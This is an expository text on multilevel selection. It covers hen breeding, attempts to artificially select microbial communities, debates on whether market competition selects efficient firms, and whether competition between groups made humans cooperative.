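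Breeders can avoid some of these drawbacks. They can keep the candidates for selection in single cages, where each hen's eggs are easy to count, and judge them by how their relatives perform in groups. Ellen and colleagues predicted that testing ten groups of full sisters for each candidate would increase the survival of crossbred hens by 35 days per generation, more than any other scheme they compared. Breeding companies already test roosters by housing their daughters together in small groups, so the companies' ordinary records include social effects even if nobody set out to measure them.

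## Why does selecting whole microbial communities often fail?

Some tasks need several species of microbe at once. Without sulfate, neither *Desulfovibrio vulgaris* nor *Methanococcus maripaludis* can turn lactate into methane alone, but the two can do it together. *Simulations reveal challenges to artificial community selection and possible strategies for success* (Xie, Yuan and Shou, 2019) cites a six-species mixture that cleared recurrent *Clostridium difficile* infections in mice, which no single member could do. Designing such a community is hard because each species may release dozens of compounds that affect the others, and many microbes won't grow alone in the laboratory. A breeder could in principle avoid these problems by selecting whole communities, as Goodnight did with two species of flour beetle, but with microbes the results have mostly been modest and hard to repeat.

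### How the procedure works

Xie and Shou (2021), in *Steering ecological-evolutionary dynamics to improve artificial selection of microbial communities*, call a newly founded community a Newborn and a mature one an Adult. One round of selection has four steps:

1. The experimenter founds many Newborns, for example in tubes of broth or pots of sterilised soil.
2. The communities grow for a fixed time, during which cells divide many times and may mutate.
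3. The experimenter measures a function of each Adult, such as how much of a pollutant it has broken down.
4. Cells from the best Adults found the next round of Newborns.

In the *propagule* method, all the cells in a Newborn come from one parent community. In the *migrant-pool* method, the experimenter mixes the best Adults and starts every Newborn from the mixture. Mixing can combine useful species from different parents, but it also makes the Newborns more alike and may separate species that worked well together.

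The procedure looks like Muir's selection of hen cages, but Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and Mitri (2019) point out in *Artificially selecting microbial communities* that an animal's genes stay in nearly the same proportions as it grows, while the species in a tube divide at different rates. An Adult can therefore have a very different composition from the Newborn it grew from, and its offspring can differ again.

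### Early successes and doubts

William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias published the first well-known experiments on selecting whole microbial communities in 2000. They added forest soil to pots of sterilised soil and planted a laboratory strain of mustard. In one line, they started each new generation with soil from the pots with the largest plants. In another, they used soil from the pots with the smallest plants. They also selected pond communities for acidity. The selected lines diverged in both experiments, but Milius reports in *Lab ecosystems show signs of evolving* that the differences grew, then shrank, then grew again.

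Wilson argued that complex systems should fluctuate like this as they evolve apart. Douglas Stoner, a biologist who accepted that selection can act at several levels, questioned how long the differences would last. Wilson's explanation is possible, but two lines changing at random could produce the same pattern. In a third experiment, Swenson's group selected pond bacteria for breaking down the pollutant 3-chloroaniline. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues note that selected communities did better than controls in both the soil and the pollutant studies, but consider the results inconclusive because the traits fluctuated and some repeats failed.

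In *The effectiveness of artificial microbial community selection* (2023), Yu, Zhang and Zhang looked for experiments with more than three species, more than three transfers and a suitable control. They found only 13, from seven publications. All 13 used a random-selection control, in which the experimenter picks the parent communities at random. The table shows six of these experiments, with the differences converted from the logarithms they reported.

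| Trait selected | Selected lines | Communities per line | Selected lines compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown of 3-chloroaniline | 4 | 15 | 0.2% higher |
| Low carbon dioxide emissions | 6 | 30 | 27% lower |
| Chitin-digesting activity | 1 | 30 | 4% higher |
| Greener leaves on a host plant | 3 | 20 | 2% higher |
| Starch-digesting activity | 1 | 24 | 64% higher |
| Breakdown of cycloheximide, an antifungal | 1 | 92 | 9 times as high |

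The average effect across all 13 experiments was a 28% improvement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 7% loss to a 76% gain. The average also depends heavily on the last two experiments in the table. The simple average of the other 11 is about 5%.

Both experiments come from *Artificially selecting bacterial communities using propagule strategies* (Chang, Osborne and colleagues, 2020). Neither shows that repeated selection improved a community. In the starch experiment, the selected line finished ahead because the control got worse. In the cycloheximide experiment, the communities came from 12 environmental samples and differed greatly from one another at the start. The response to selection stopped once all the communities were descendants of the best one. Selection had found the best of the starting communities, which a single round of testing might also have done.

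Yu and colleagues found that selection worked better without mixing and with more communities per line. But the evidence on mixing is weak because both of Chang's experiments used the propagule method. If those two experiments are excluded, the simple average is about 3% without mixing and 6% with it.

Random change can also look like a response to selection. The proportions of species in a community drift by chance from one transfer to the next. Five of the 13 experiments had only one selected line, so they can't show how much of its difference from the control is drift. In *Understanding microbial community dynamics to improve optimal microbiome selection*, Wright, Gibson and Christie-Oleza (2019) selected seawater communities for chitin-digesting activity, pooling the best three of 30 at each transfer. In nine of 14 transfers, the selected line did worse than the randomly chosen one. They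 had fixed the growing time at nine days and concluded that they should have transferred the communities when activity peaked.

### Does selection beat a simple search?

A random-selection control shows whether choosing the best parents works better than choosing parents by chance. But an engineer wants to know whether selection works better than testing all the starting communities and keeping the best one. In *Engineering complex communities by directed evolution* (2021), Chang, Vila and Sanchez made this comparison in simulations. They adapted 12 published selection procedures and applied each to 100 sets of 96 communities. A typical community started with a million cells from about 230 species, which competed for 90 resources.

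Each procedure ran for 20 rounds with selection, then 20 without it to let the communities settle. In a no-selection line, each of the original 96 communities founded its own successor every time. All 12 procedures raised the average function above that of the no-selection line, but on average, the best community they produced was worse than the best one in that line.

Both results can be true because discarding poor communities raises the average without creating a better one. For example, if three communities score 1, 2 and 9, and the next three all descend from the best one and match its score, the average rises from 4 to 9 but the best score is still 9. Selecting too early can even discard the community that would have become the best. The simulated communities usually took more than five rounds to reach a stable state, in which each Adult has the same composition as its parent. Their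 ranking after the first round correlated only moderately (0.42) with their ranking once stable, so early selection often kept communities that did well at first but turned out mediocre.

The procedures also produced too little new variation. If a species makes up half of the parent community, its share would typically vary by only 0.05 percentage points among founding samples of a million cells, so offspring of the same parent would be almost identical. Among samples of ten cells, its share would vary by about 16 points. According to Chang and colleagues, a million cells is at the low end of what experimenters commonly use.

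The species in these simulations could not evolve, and in the main version contributing to the function did not put a species at a disadvantage, so cheats cannot explain the failure. Chang and colleagues report that their main findings also held when contributing was a disadvantage and when the function depended on interactions between species. But these results come from simulations, and Chang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had included a no-selection line.

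### Unequal founders and free riders

A microbial community that makes a useful product often contains mutants that save resources by not making it. Xie, Yuan and Shou studied this problem by simulating two species, the Helper and the Manufacturer. The Helper consumes a resource and releases a by-product. The Manufacturer consumes both and makes the product the experimenter wants. Making the product slows the Manufacturer's growth, so mutants that make less of it grow faster and spread within the community.

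Selection between communities should remove these mutants, because a community with many free riders makes less product per cell. Arias-Sánchez and colleagues explain why it often fails. When an experimenter founds Newborns by pipetting, some get slightly more cells than others. A community that starts larger can make more product in total even if it contains free riders. The experimenter then chooses it as a parent, and its offspring inherit the free riders but not the extra starting cells.

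Xie, Yuan and Shou found three ways to reduce this problem. Experimenters can count cells with a machine instead of pipetting a volume of liquid, so that Newborns start out more alike. They can also select the top 10% of communities, instead of having the single best one produce as many Newborns as it can, so that good communities with a poor start get another chance. Longer rounds help too, because communities that start at different sizes end at similar ones once they have used up the resources.

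But longer rounds give free riders more time to spread, so no single length is best for both problems. The simulated pair was also unusually easy to work with, because its two species naturally returned to a steady ratio. A soil sample contains far more species, and most of their interactions are unknown.

### Rafting a waterfall

Lee, Shou and Park (2025), in *The success of artificial selection for collective composition*, worked out when selection between communities can keep up with the spread of fast-growing cells inside them. Their communities contain fast- and slow-growing cells, and the aim is a particular share of each in the Adult. Slow cells occasionally mutate into fast ones. A similar problem is common in biotechnology, where mutations can easily break an engineered chemical pathway that slows a cell's growth.

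In the main simulations, ten Newborns of 1,000 cells each grew until the slow cells had multiplied about 11-fold. The Adult closest to the target then founded the next ten Newborns. If f is the share of fast cells at the start of a round, and mutation is ignored, the average share after growth is

fW / (1 − f + fW)

where W is the factor by which the ratio of fast to slow cells increases. It equals e^(ωτ), where ω is the growth advantage of the fast cells and τ is the length of the round. In the simulations, W was about 1.15. Fast cells therefore gained 1.4 percentage points per round when they started at 10%, 3.6 points when they started at 50%, and 1.2 points when they started at 90%. The increase is largest in the middle because both types are common there. When fast cells are rare, few cells have the advantage, and when they are common, few slow cells remain to displace.

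Selection between communities has to cancel this increase by using the random differences among ten Adults. Under the model's rules, picking the Adult with the fewest fast cells lowers their share by about two points when f is 10% or 90%, and by about three points when it is 50%. Selection can therefore outweigh the increase when f is very low or very high, but not when it is near 50%.

The simulations had three kinds of outcome:

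- With a target of 90% fast cells, communities reached the target from any starting point.
- With a target of 50%, they never reached it. Wherever they started, the share of fast cells settled at about 70%.
- With a target of 10%, they reached it only if they started with few enough fast cells. Communities that started at 45% or 95% ended at about 70%.

Lee and colleagues compare selection between communities to rowing a raft, and selection within them to a waterfall that carries the raft towards fewer slow-growing cells. The raft can stay in the calm pool at the top or move around in the pool at the bottom, but it can't stop halfway down the drop or climb back up. Experimenters often want a community with an intermediate mix, which corresponds to the middle of the drop, because a function that needs both types of cell works best when neither is rare.

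Smaller Newborn communities help most because they vary more. In this model, communities that started with 700 cells or fewer could reach any target. Adding more communities helps much less. Going from ten to 100 typically moves the best one from about 1.5 to about 2.5 standard deviations from the average. Starting each community with a tenth as many cells makes the standard deviation itself about three times as large, and takes less work than growing ten times as many communities.

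With three types of cell, selection may fail even when a community starts in a region where selection between communities is strong enough and its target lies in the same region. Some simulated communities left that region on the way to the target and never returned.

In this model, choosing the single best community worked better than choosing the top 5%, the opposite of what Xie, Yuan and Shou found. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to luck that offspring don't inherit, such as a larger founding sample. Their model leaves out this kind of luck, but real experiments have plenty of it. The model also assumes that cells keep growing exponentially and that the two types do not interact, so its exact thresholds would not apply to a real community.

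### What seems to work better

In the remedies that Chang and colleagues tested in simulations, the experimenter lets communities settle before choosing the best one, then keeps one copy of it intact and makes 95 altered versions. These also settle before the next comparison. Because the original remains available, a bad set of alterations does no lasting harm.

One way to make the altered versions is to dilute the community until each new version starts from only about ten cells. Much larger samples varied too little, while samples of about one cell lost too many species. In the patch model, by contrast, a single founder worked best. One cell can pass on everything that matters about a patch of near-identical cells, but it can't pass on more than one species.

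Another way is to add about 100 cells from outside, belonging to some 45 species. Adding species and diluting worked better together than either did alone:

| Method of altering the best community | Average gain over the best unselected community |
|---|---|
| Strong dilution | 155 |
| New species from outside | 438 |
| Both | 641 |

The units are arbitrary, but a positive number means that selection found something a simple search would have missed. Chang and colleagues also built communities by mixing the species that contributed most to the function. These mixtures usually scored higher than the selected communities at first, but when other species invaded, their average score fell to 530, compared with 1,261 for the selected communities and 660 for the best unselected ones. Repeatedly adding species during selection had left only combinations that could withstand newcomers, though nobody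 had selected for that directly.

Experimenters can also take communities apart and recombine their members. In *Artificial selection improves pollutant degradation by bacterial communities*, Arias-Sánchez, Vessman and colleagues (2024) began with 29 communities of four known species each. In every round, they chose the ten that broke down an industrial pollutant best, then assembled 29 new communities with similar combinations of species, always in equal proportions. After 18 rounds, the best community broke down the pollutant better than the best one in the first round.

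This method avoids the problem of unequal founding samples because the experimenters control the proportions. It also keeps producing new combinations to choose from. Most species had changed little by the end, so the improvement came mainly from finding better combinations rather than from the evolution of better degraders. Some members of the successful communities were free riders. Others degraded the pollutant poorly alone but helped their partners, so tests of single species would probably have missed them.

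*Novel artificial selection method improves function of simulated microbial communities* (Vessman, Guridi-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach in simulations. The method explored many combinations and found communities that performed well, but it did not stop the species from evolving to invest less in breaking down toxins and more in growth. Total performance hardly suffered, because faster growth made up for the lower investment. Recombining communities thus does more to solve the problem of variation than to resolve the conflict within them.

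The remedies are less convenient. Selecting whole communities was originally attractive because the breeder did not need to know what was in them. But recombination requires species that the experimenter can identify, separate and grow alone, which rules out much of what lives in soil.

### Can communities evolve better heredity?

In all these methods, the experimenter works around weak inheritance. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020) asked whether selection could improve inheritance itself. In their model, each droplet contains two competing types of cell, red and blue, and the droplet's colour depends on their proportions. Selection removes droplets whose colour is far from the target, and samples from the remaining droplets replace them.

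At first, droplets passed on their colour poorly because one cell type grew faster and the small samples used to start new droplets often had the wrong proportions. But over many rounds of selection, the cells' interactions evolved until droplets returned to the target colour even when they started with the wrong mixture.

The standard equations for two competing species show how this is possible. With N₁ red cells and N₂ blue cells, measured relative to the number that either type could reach alone, they are:

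dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − N₁ − a₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − N₂ − a₂₁N₁)

The growth rates are r₁ and r₂. The number a₁₂ measures how strongly blue cells hold back red ones, compared with how strongly red cells hold back one another, and a₂₁ is the reverse. If both numbers are below 1, the two types coexist, and growth stops when both brackets equal zero. The ratio of red to blue is then

N₁/N₂ = (1 − a₁₂) / (1 − a₂₁)

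This ratio doesn't depend on the founding numbers or the growth rates. If a₁₂ and a₂₁ are equal, a droplet ends up half red and half blue whether it was founded by ten red cells and five blue ones or by five red and ten blue. Mutations that change a₁₂ or a₂₁ change the final colour, so selection on colour can adjust these two parameters.

This correction works only if the droplets have time to reach the steady ratio. As Lee and colleagues describe the model, both types first evolved to grow faster, while chance differences between founding samples kept the slower one from disappearing. Eventually they grew fast enough to use up their shared resource before the end of each round. Only then could selection on how they competed stabilise the proportions. Nearly any target composition became possible, including the intermediate ones that the waterfall model could not reach. In that model, growth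 never slows and the cells do not interact, so nothing inside the community corrects a bad starting ratio.

So heredity depends at first on the founding samples and later on interactions between the cells. This is a form of endogenization, but only of heredity, one of the three Darwinian properties.

Laboratory equipment for such an experiment already exists. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes tubes holding rows of droplets separated by oil, with up to about ten million bacteria in each droplet. The equipment can measure each droplet's colour, discard dull droplets and split the brightest in two. The institute presents the model as groundwork for planned experiments, so the evidence for evolved community heredity is still theoretical. Even if the experiments succeed, the droplets would still need a machine to supply fresh food, choose the parents and split them.

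## Does market competition select firms?

Customers choose products, lenders choose borrowers, and a firm closes when it runs out of money. Nobody measures a trait across the firms in an industry and decides which to keep, as a breeder does with groups. Economists have argued since the early 1950s about whether market competition amounts to natural selection, and whether it favours efficient firms.

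### Profit as a survival test

Economics textbooks usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, objected that this gives managers no guidance when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of heavy losses, neither is the "maximum". Alchian argued instead that firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasons for acting as they did.

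Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long everyone still moving is on that road. If the stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course. Industries can change in the same way. After wages rise, every owner might truthfully say they had not adjusted their workforce. But firms that already used fewer workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the industry's average number of workers per machine falls.

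However, long survival is weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when its scores are level again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand years. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and one can't judge whether it was without knowing how many firms started.

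In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that firms behave as if they knew their costs and demand and maximised their expected returns, much as an expert billiard player shoots as if he could solve the equations of motion. He thought that firms that came close to this would prosper and expand, while the rest would lose resources and survive only as long as outsiders supplied more. Alchian had claimed only that survivors do better than their actual competitors, just as someone wins a race even if all the runners loaf. The difference matters because selection can act only on behaviour that already exists, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, so competition cannot select a profit-maximising firm if there isn't one.

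### What did the critics object to?

The economist Edith Penrose attacked such biological analogies in 1952. According to Levallois, in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*, she argued that they leave out human motives, which any theory of the firm must include. She also thought they made the growth of large firms seem inevitable and drew attention away from public policy. She quoted John D. Rockefeller, who had compared the growth of a big business to that of a prize rose, which requires sacrificing the buds around it.

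The objection about motives is only partly fair to Alchian. He did not deny that managers have goals, and he added imitation and trial and error to his random model. The political objection is stronger because firms that survive under one set of laws might fail under another, so their survival does not show that the laws are good.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in his 1964 dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that his models of an evolving industry gave Friedman's result only under certain assumptions, several of which Friedman had not mentioned. One of these was probably that a firm's behaviour persists over time. Friedman allowed that this behaviour might come from habit or from chance. A successful firm that acts from habit will probably repeat what worked. But if behaviour comes from chance, this year's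 profit doesn't predict next year's behaviour, so the growth of successful firms does not make successful behaviour more common.

Blume and Easley review later models that weaken the argument further. Dutta and Radner showed in 1999 that firms that maximise expected profit are not the most likely to survive. A firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends pays out everything above a certain reserve, and a long enough run of losses will exhaust any fixed reserve. A firm that saved more and paid its owners less could last longer. Blume and Easley themselves found that when prices depend on what all firms do, the ranking of firms by profit can keep changing, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

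Outside investors do not always correct this. Those with accurate beliefs would not fund an inefficient firm, but over-optimistic ones might. In models where people can trade on every possible outcome and are equally patient, investors with accurate beliefs eventually hold all the wealth. When some of those trades are unavailable, optimists can push asset prices so high that investors with accurate beliefs prefer to spend now, and save too little to keep a lasting share of the wealth.

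### What do firms inherit?

Winter and Richard Nelson developed a fuller theory in their 1982 book, *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Its basic unit is the *routine*, a regular way of doing something, such as a bakery's way of ordering flour, setting prices or training staff. A firm inherits its routines from its own past. Firms create variation by searching for new routines, and selection works through firms' growth and exit.

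In their models, profitable firms buy more equipment and unprofitable ones shrink. Suppose two firms start with equal capital and reinvest everything they earn. If one gains 10% a year and the other loses 5%, the profitable firm will hold about 81% of their combined capital after ten years. Most of the industry's production then follows that firm's routines, although neither firm has founded another.

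Firms' search for better methods makes this process unlike biological evolution. In some of the models, firms search only when profits are poor, whereas mutations arise whether or not an organism needs them. Nelson stresses that people often innovate and choose among innovations deliberately, with good knowledge of what they are doing.

Stoelhorst (2005) concludes from the history of the chipmaker Intel that theorists should not treat routines as genes. Intel began by making memory chips. In the 1980s, a rule that gave factory capacity to the products with the highest margins shifted production towards microprocessors before senior managers decided to leave the memory business. The company changed because its products competed for capacity inside it, and this kind of selection can't be detected by counting surviving firms.

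### Selection and learning in productivity growth

An industry can become more productive because productive firms gain market share or because individual firms improve. Economists separate the two effects with a calculation like this one:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share before | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Productivity before | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Market share after | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
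| Productivity after | 104 | 121 | 114.2 |

The average rises by 4.2. To find the effect of shifting shares, multiply each firm's change in share by its old productivity:

(−0.1 × 100) + (0.1 × 120) = 2.0

To find the effect of change inside firms, multiply each firm's improvement by its new share:

(0.4 × 4) + (0.6 × 1) = 2.2

This is Price's equation with market share in place of offspring, but the split depends on the weights. With old shares and new productivities, change inside firms accounts for 2.5 and shifting shares for 1.7, because the firm that lost customers improved more. Some economists report the 0.3 difference as a separate term. They also add terms for entry and exit, since the average also rises when a below-average firm closes.

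The calculation does not identify causes. Firm B may have gained customers because of advertising rather than its higher productivity. Changes inside firms do not always come from learning, either. If a firm has two equally large factories with productivities of 90 and 110 and closes the less productive one, its productivity rises from 100 to 110 without either factory improving.

### How strong is selection in practice?

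*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2013) reports that learning inside firms contributes more to manufacturing productivity growth than selection between them in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Larger firms drive most of this learning. More productive firms did not grow much faster than others in any of the four countries. Recent improvements in a firm's relative productivity predicted its growth better than the level of that productivity did, but still weakly. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms.

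Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, found a similar pattern in Italian and French industry. Efficient firms earned persistently higher profits, but neither efficiency nor profit was closely related to growth. Firms thus differ in lasting ways, as selection requires, but the better ones don't take much market share from the rest. This counts against Friedman's argument, which relies on successful firms expanding. Alchian's claim requires only that firms with persistent losses eventually close.

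Most studies of this kind measure productivity by revenue, which mixes efficiency with price. Suppose one bakery makes 100 loaves per hour of labour and sells them at $1 each, while another makes 90 and sells them at $1.20. The first bakery is more efficient, but it earns $100 per hour of labour while the second earns $108. If their costs are the same, the second is more profitable and more likely to survive.

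Markets select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied American industries where they could observe each plant's prices and quantities separately. Physically efficient plants tended to charge less, so revenue figures hid part of their advantage. Earlier studies had therefore underestimated how much both efficiency and demand affect survival. New plants also charged less than established ones, so revenue figures understate their efficiency and their contribution to the industry's growth.

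However, Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017) found in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?* that higher relative productivity improved new American firms' odds of survival, while relative profitability had no significant effect. The two results may be compatible, because productivity in firm-level data usually includes prices and so reflects demand. These measures of fitness explained only a modest part of which firms closed.

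### What counts as an offspring firm?

A growing firm has high fitness in the MLS1 sense, which counts members rather than new groups. For MLS2, firms must produce other firms. The clearest cases are franchises and spin-offs founded by former employees. For example, eight engineers left William Shockley's laboratory in 1957 and founded Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them left Fairchild in 1968 to found Intel.

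Offspring firms vary greatly in how faithfully they copy their parents. A franchise gets a manual and a brand, and the franchisor often inspects it. The founders of a spin-off bring what they know, but they may have left because they disliked how the old firm worked. Intel copies its own factories much more closely than most spin-offs copy their parents. Under its "Copy Exactly" policy, new plants reproduce the equipment and settings of the plant where engineers developed the manufacturing process.

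Routines also spread between firms that have no common ancestry. Alchian treated imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity, and thought that many business conventions, such as standard markups, began as copies of something that had worked. An imitator can take its pricing from one rival and its accounting from another, so it has no single parent. It also can't be sure which features made those rivals successful. Alchian saw an advantage in this uncertainty, because an imperfect copy sometimes works better than the original.

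Firms therefore meet Lewontin's conditions unevenly. They vary widely and differ in fitness, though the fitness differences are hard to predict. Heredity is usually stronger between a firm and its own past than between a parent firm and its offspring. Some philosophers conclude from Nelson and Winter's models that natural selection does not require reproduction. If so, firms are a good example of evolution by natural selection, but not of groups that evolve by producing similar groups.

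### Law as a scaffold

The law does much to make a firm a distinct unit. A company can own property, sign contracts and outlive its founders. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, the creditors can take the shares but not the company's machines. This legal separation keeps a firm's assets together, as the edge of a patch keeps cells together. Bankruptcy law closes failed firms and releases their equipment and buildings to others, much as a patch refills after its cells die.

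Limited liability, which means shareholders can lose only what they put in, makes it easier to start firms and encourages riskier ones. Suppose investors put $100 into a venture with equal chances of gaining $200 and losing $300. If they must cover every loss, they lose $50 on average. If their loss stops at $100, they gain $50 on average, and creditors bear the other $200 when the venture fails. The rule increases variation among firms, but some of the additional firms are bad bets that survive their early years at their creditors' risk.

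Employment law affects how firms reproduce and how much they mix. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. This makes spin-offs easier, but it also lets knowledge flow between existing firms, which makes them more alike. Laws can also change the trait under selection. A tax on pollution makes clean production more profitable, so the legislature partly acts as a breeder. Selection weakens when a government rescues failing firms, as it did in the bacterial experiments when few lineages died.

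The comparison with an ecological scaffold has limits. Partnerships and family businesses existed long before most firms could get limited liability, so these laws strengthened firms' Darwinian properties rather than creating them. Firms also lobby to change the law, so it is not fully external to them in the way the tide is to cells in a tidal pool. No one has cleanly tested what would remain of these properties without legal support, because even firms that operate outside the law usually trade with people who rely on it.

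### Does competition between firms make workers more cooperative?

Competition between firms could also change the people who work in them. If firms whose workers cooperate are more likely to survive, more people will work in cooperative firms and learn their norms. This would be *cultural group selection*, in which norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, or are copied by them. Darwinian Business' *cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) describes a test of this idea by the economists Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele.

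The first evidence comes from surveys that asked whether most people can be trusted. Americans who worked in more competitive industries were more likely to say yes. Trust also rose in US states where competition increased after bank deregulation. In German data that followed the same people over time, workers became more trusting after they moved to a more competitive industry. The German comparison is the most useful because it rules out fixed differences between people as the explanation. But someone who changes industry may also get a better job or nicer colleagues, and deregulation affects incomes as well as competition.

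The economists then ran a laboratory experiment with a *public goods game*. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping their own money. In the competitive version, players received nothing if their group contributed less than a rival group. They contributed more than players in the ordinary game, and their contributions did not decline over the rounds. Afterwards, they also reported more trust in people generally.

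The higher contributions do not require any selection of norms, because competition changed the payoffs. Suppose four players each start with 20 tokens and contribute 10, and the experimenter doubles the pool. Each then has 30 tokens, provided the group wins. Contributing one more token costs a player half a token, because half of it comes back. With an even chance of winning, the expected cost is a quarter of a token. The extra token is therefore worth contributing if it raises the group's chance of winning by more than about 0.8 percentage points, so even a selfish player could easily decide to contribute it.

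An earlier experiment supports this explanation. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (2008), competition sharply increased contributions even though the experimenters formed new groups every round, so no group lasted long enough to pass on a norm. Average earnings also rose, whereas in games where players can pay to punish one another, the cost of punishment often outweighs the gain from cooperation.

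The rise in reported trust is harder to explain by incentives alone, since nobody paid players for their survey answers. It suggests that people who cooperate because it benefits them may come to expect cooperation elsewhere. But competition can also reduce trust. *Improving Trust in Declaration-Based Exchange* (2026) reviews evidence that market incentives sometimes make people more calculating and crowd out moral concerns. Competition builds trust more reliably when buyers can see sellers' past behavior and choose the honest ones.

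## Did competition between groups make humans cooperative?

People pay taxes, give directions to strangers and fight beside soldiers they have never met. Kinship can explain help for relatives, and *reciprocity* (helping those who help in return) can explain help for regular partners. Reputation extends reciprocity to more people, but *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that keeping track of everyone's record becomes much harder as a group grows. Darwin suggested another explanation in *The Descent of Man*, that a tribe with many members ready to help one another and to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes.

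This idea has a genetic version and a cultural one. In the genetic version, genes for helpfulness spread because members of winning tribes leave more descendants. In cultural group selection, it is norms and institutions that spread, by three routes:

- **Conquest or extinction:** groups with effective norms grow faster, found daughter groups or defeat their neighbours, while other groups break up.
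- **Migration:** people leave badly run groups for better ones and adopt the norms they find there.
- **Imitation:** members of a struggling group copy the practices of a successful one.

A norm can spread through migration and imitation as well as through deaths. But all three make groups more alike, which reduces the variation between groups that selection needs.

Even a little migration eventually makes two populations genetically alike, but cultural differences can survive a steady flow of people if newcomers tend to copy the local majority. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* explains that migrants can change their culture but not their genes. For example, *How culture shapes choices related to fertility and mortality* reports that the populations on either side of Switzerland's language border are nearly identical genetically, yet make different choices about health and having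 children.

### How different must groups be?

Price's equation shows how much groups must differ for a costly form of cooperation to spread. Let F be the share of a trait's variation that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size that average 50% cooperators, F is the square of the difference between their proportions of cooperators. In the earlier example, with 80% and 20% cooperators, F is 0.6², or 0.36.

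Let g be the difference in mean fitness between a group of cooperators and a group of defectors, and c the cost of cooperating compared with defecting in the same group. Selection between groups is proportional to gF, and selection within them to c(1 − F). Cooperation spreads if

g/c > (1 − F)/F

In the example, g is 4, because cooperators on their own would leave five offspring each and defectors on their own would leave one. The cost c is 1, so g/c is 4. This exceeds the threshold of 0.64/0.36, or about 1.8, so cooperators increase.

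The gain g is the total benefit b minus the cooperators' costs c. *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (Beheim and Bell, 2024) uses b instead of g, so the same rule becomes F > c/b.

Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F for neighbouring countries in 2009, using the World Values Survey for culture and published genetic data for genes. Khan uses their median values in *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* to calculate thresholds of 14.15 for culture and 311.5 for genes. The mean values of F, about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes, give thresholds of 11.5 and 199. With either medians or means, a gene for cooperation would need to benefit its group roughly 20 times as much as a norm would for the same loss to the individual.

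In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, Handley and Mathew (2020) measured F among herders in Kenya and compared it with other estimates. The table converts several of these values into thresholds and shows what each would mean for two equal groups that average 50%.

| Trait and groups | F | Equivalent difference | g/c must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
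| Norms, Kenyan ethnic groups | 0.087 to 0.215 | 65% v 35% to 73% v 27% | 10.5 to 3.7 |
| Norms, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 63% v 37% | 14 |
| Genes, hunter-gatherers (Bowles's estimate) | 0.076 | 64% v 36% | 12 |
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.003 | 53% v 47% | 312 |
| Genes, 27 adjacent Congolese ethnic groups (highest value) | 0.002 | 52% v 48% | 499 |

The genetic version depends heavily on an estimate that the economist Samuel Bowles published in 2006. If that estimate is right, genes varied almost as much between ancient groups as norms do between modern countries. Bell and colleagues doubted that any living neighbours differ that much genetically, though they accepted that smaller populations in the past would have drifted further apart. Nobody can survey the norms of ancient groups either, so the comparison relies on data from modern people for both genes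 and norms.

The threshold is a rough guide for culture because a norm's fitness is the number of people who adopt it, and costs and benefits are hard to measure in adopters. The rule also assumes that each cooperator adds the same benefit whatever the others do. Beheim and Bell show that when this assumption fails, large differences between groups can even slow the spread of a useful trait. A whale hunt, for example, needs a harpooner, a helmsman and a blacksmith, and a group in which everyone has the same skill can't benefit from the combination.

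Punishment can remove the threshold. If a group punishes people who break a norm, those who obey it may be no worse off than those who break it, so c is zero or negative. Effective punishment that burdens punishers little can keep almost any norm in place, including useless ones. Competition between groups then affects which of many stable norms become common, and nobody has to sacrifice anything for a useful norm to spread. This probably describes most real institutions better than a model of pure altruism does.

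### Was ancient warfare deadly enough?

Bowles argued in 2006 that war could have favoured genetic altruism, especially if food sharing and monogamy reduced the reproductive advantage of selfish people. In 2009 he combined archaeological evidence with reports on recent hunter-gatherers and estimated that warfare caused about 14% of deaths. He calculated that warfare on this scale could have favoured altruistic behaviour that was quite harmful to the individual.

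The estimate is controversial because there is little direct evidence of war before the end of the last ice age, and recent hunter-gatherers may not be typical of earlier ones. Even a more accurate death rate would not settle the question because, as Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Super-additive cooperation*, one would also need to know which groups fought each other and who died. It matters which groups fought because when two cooperative groups fight, a cooperative group loses whichever side wins.

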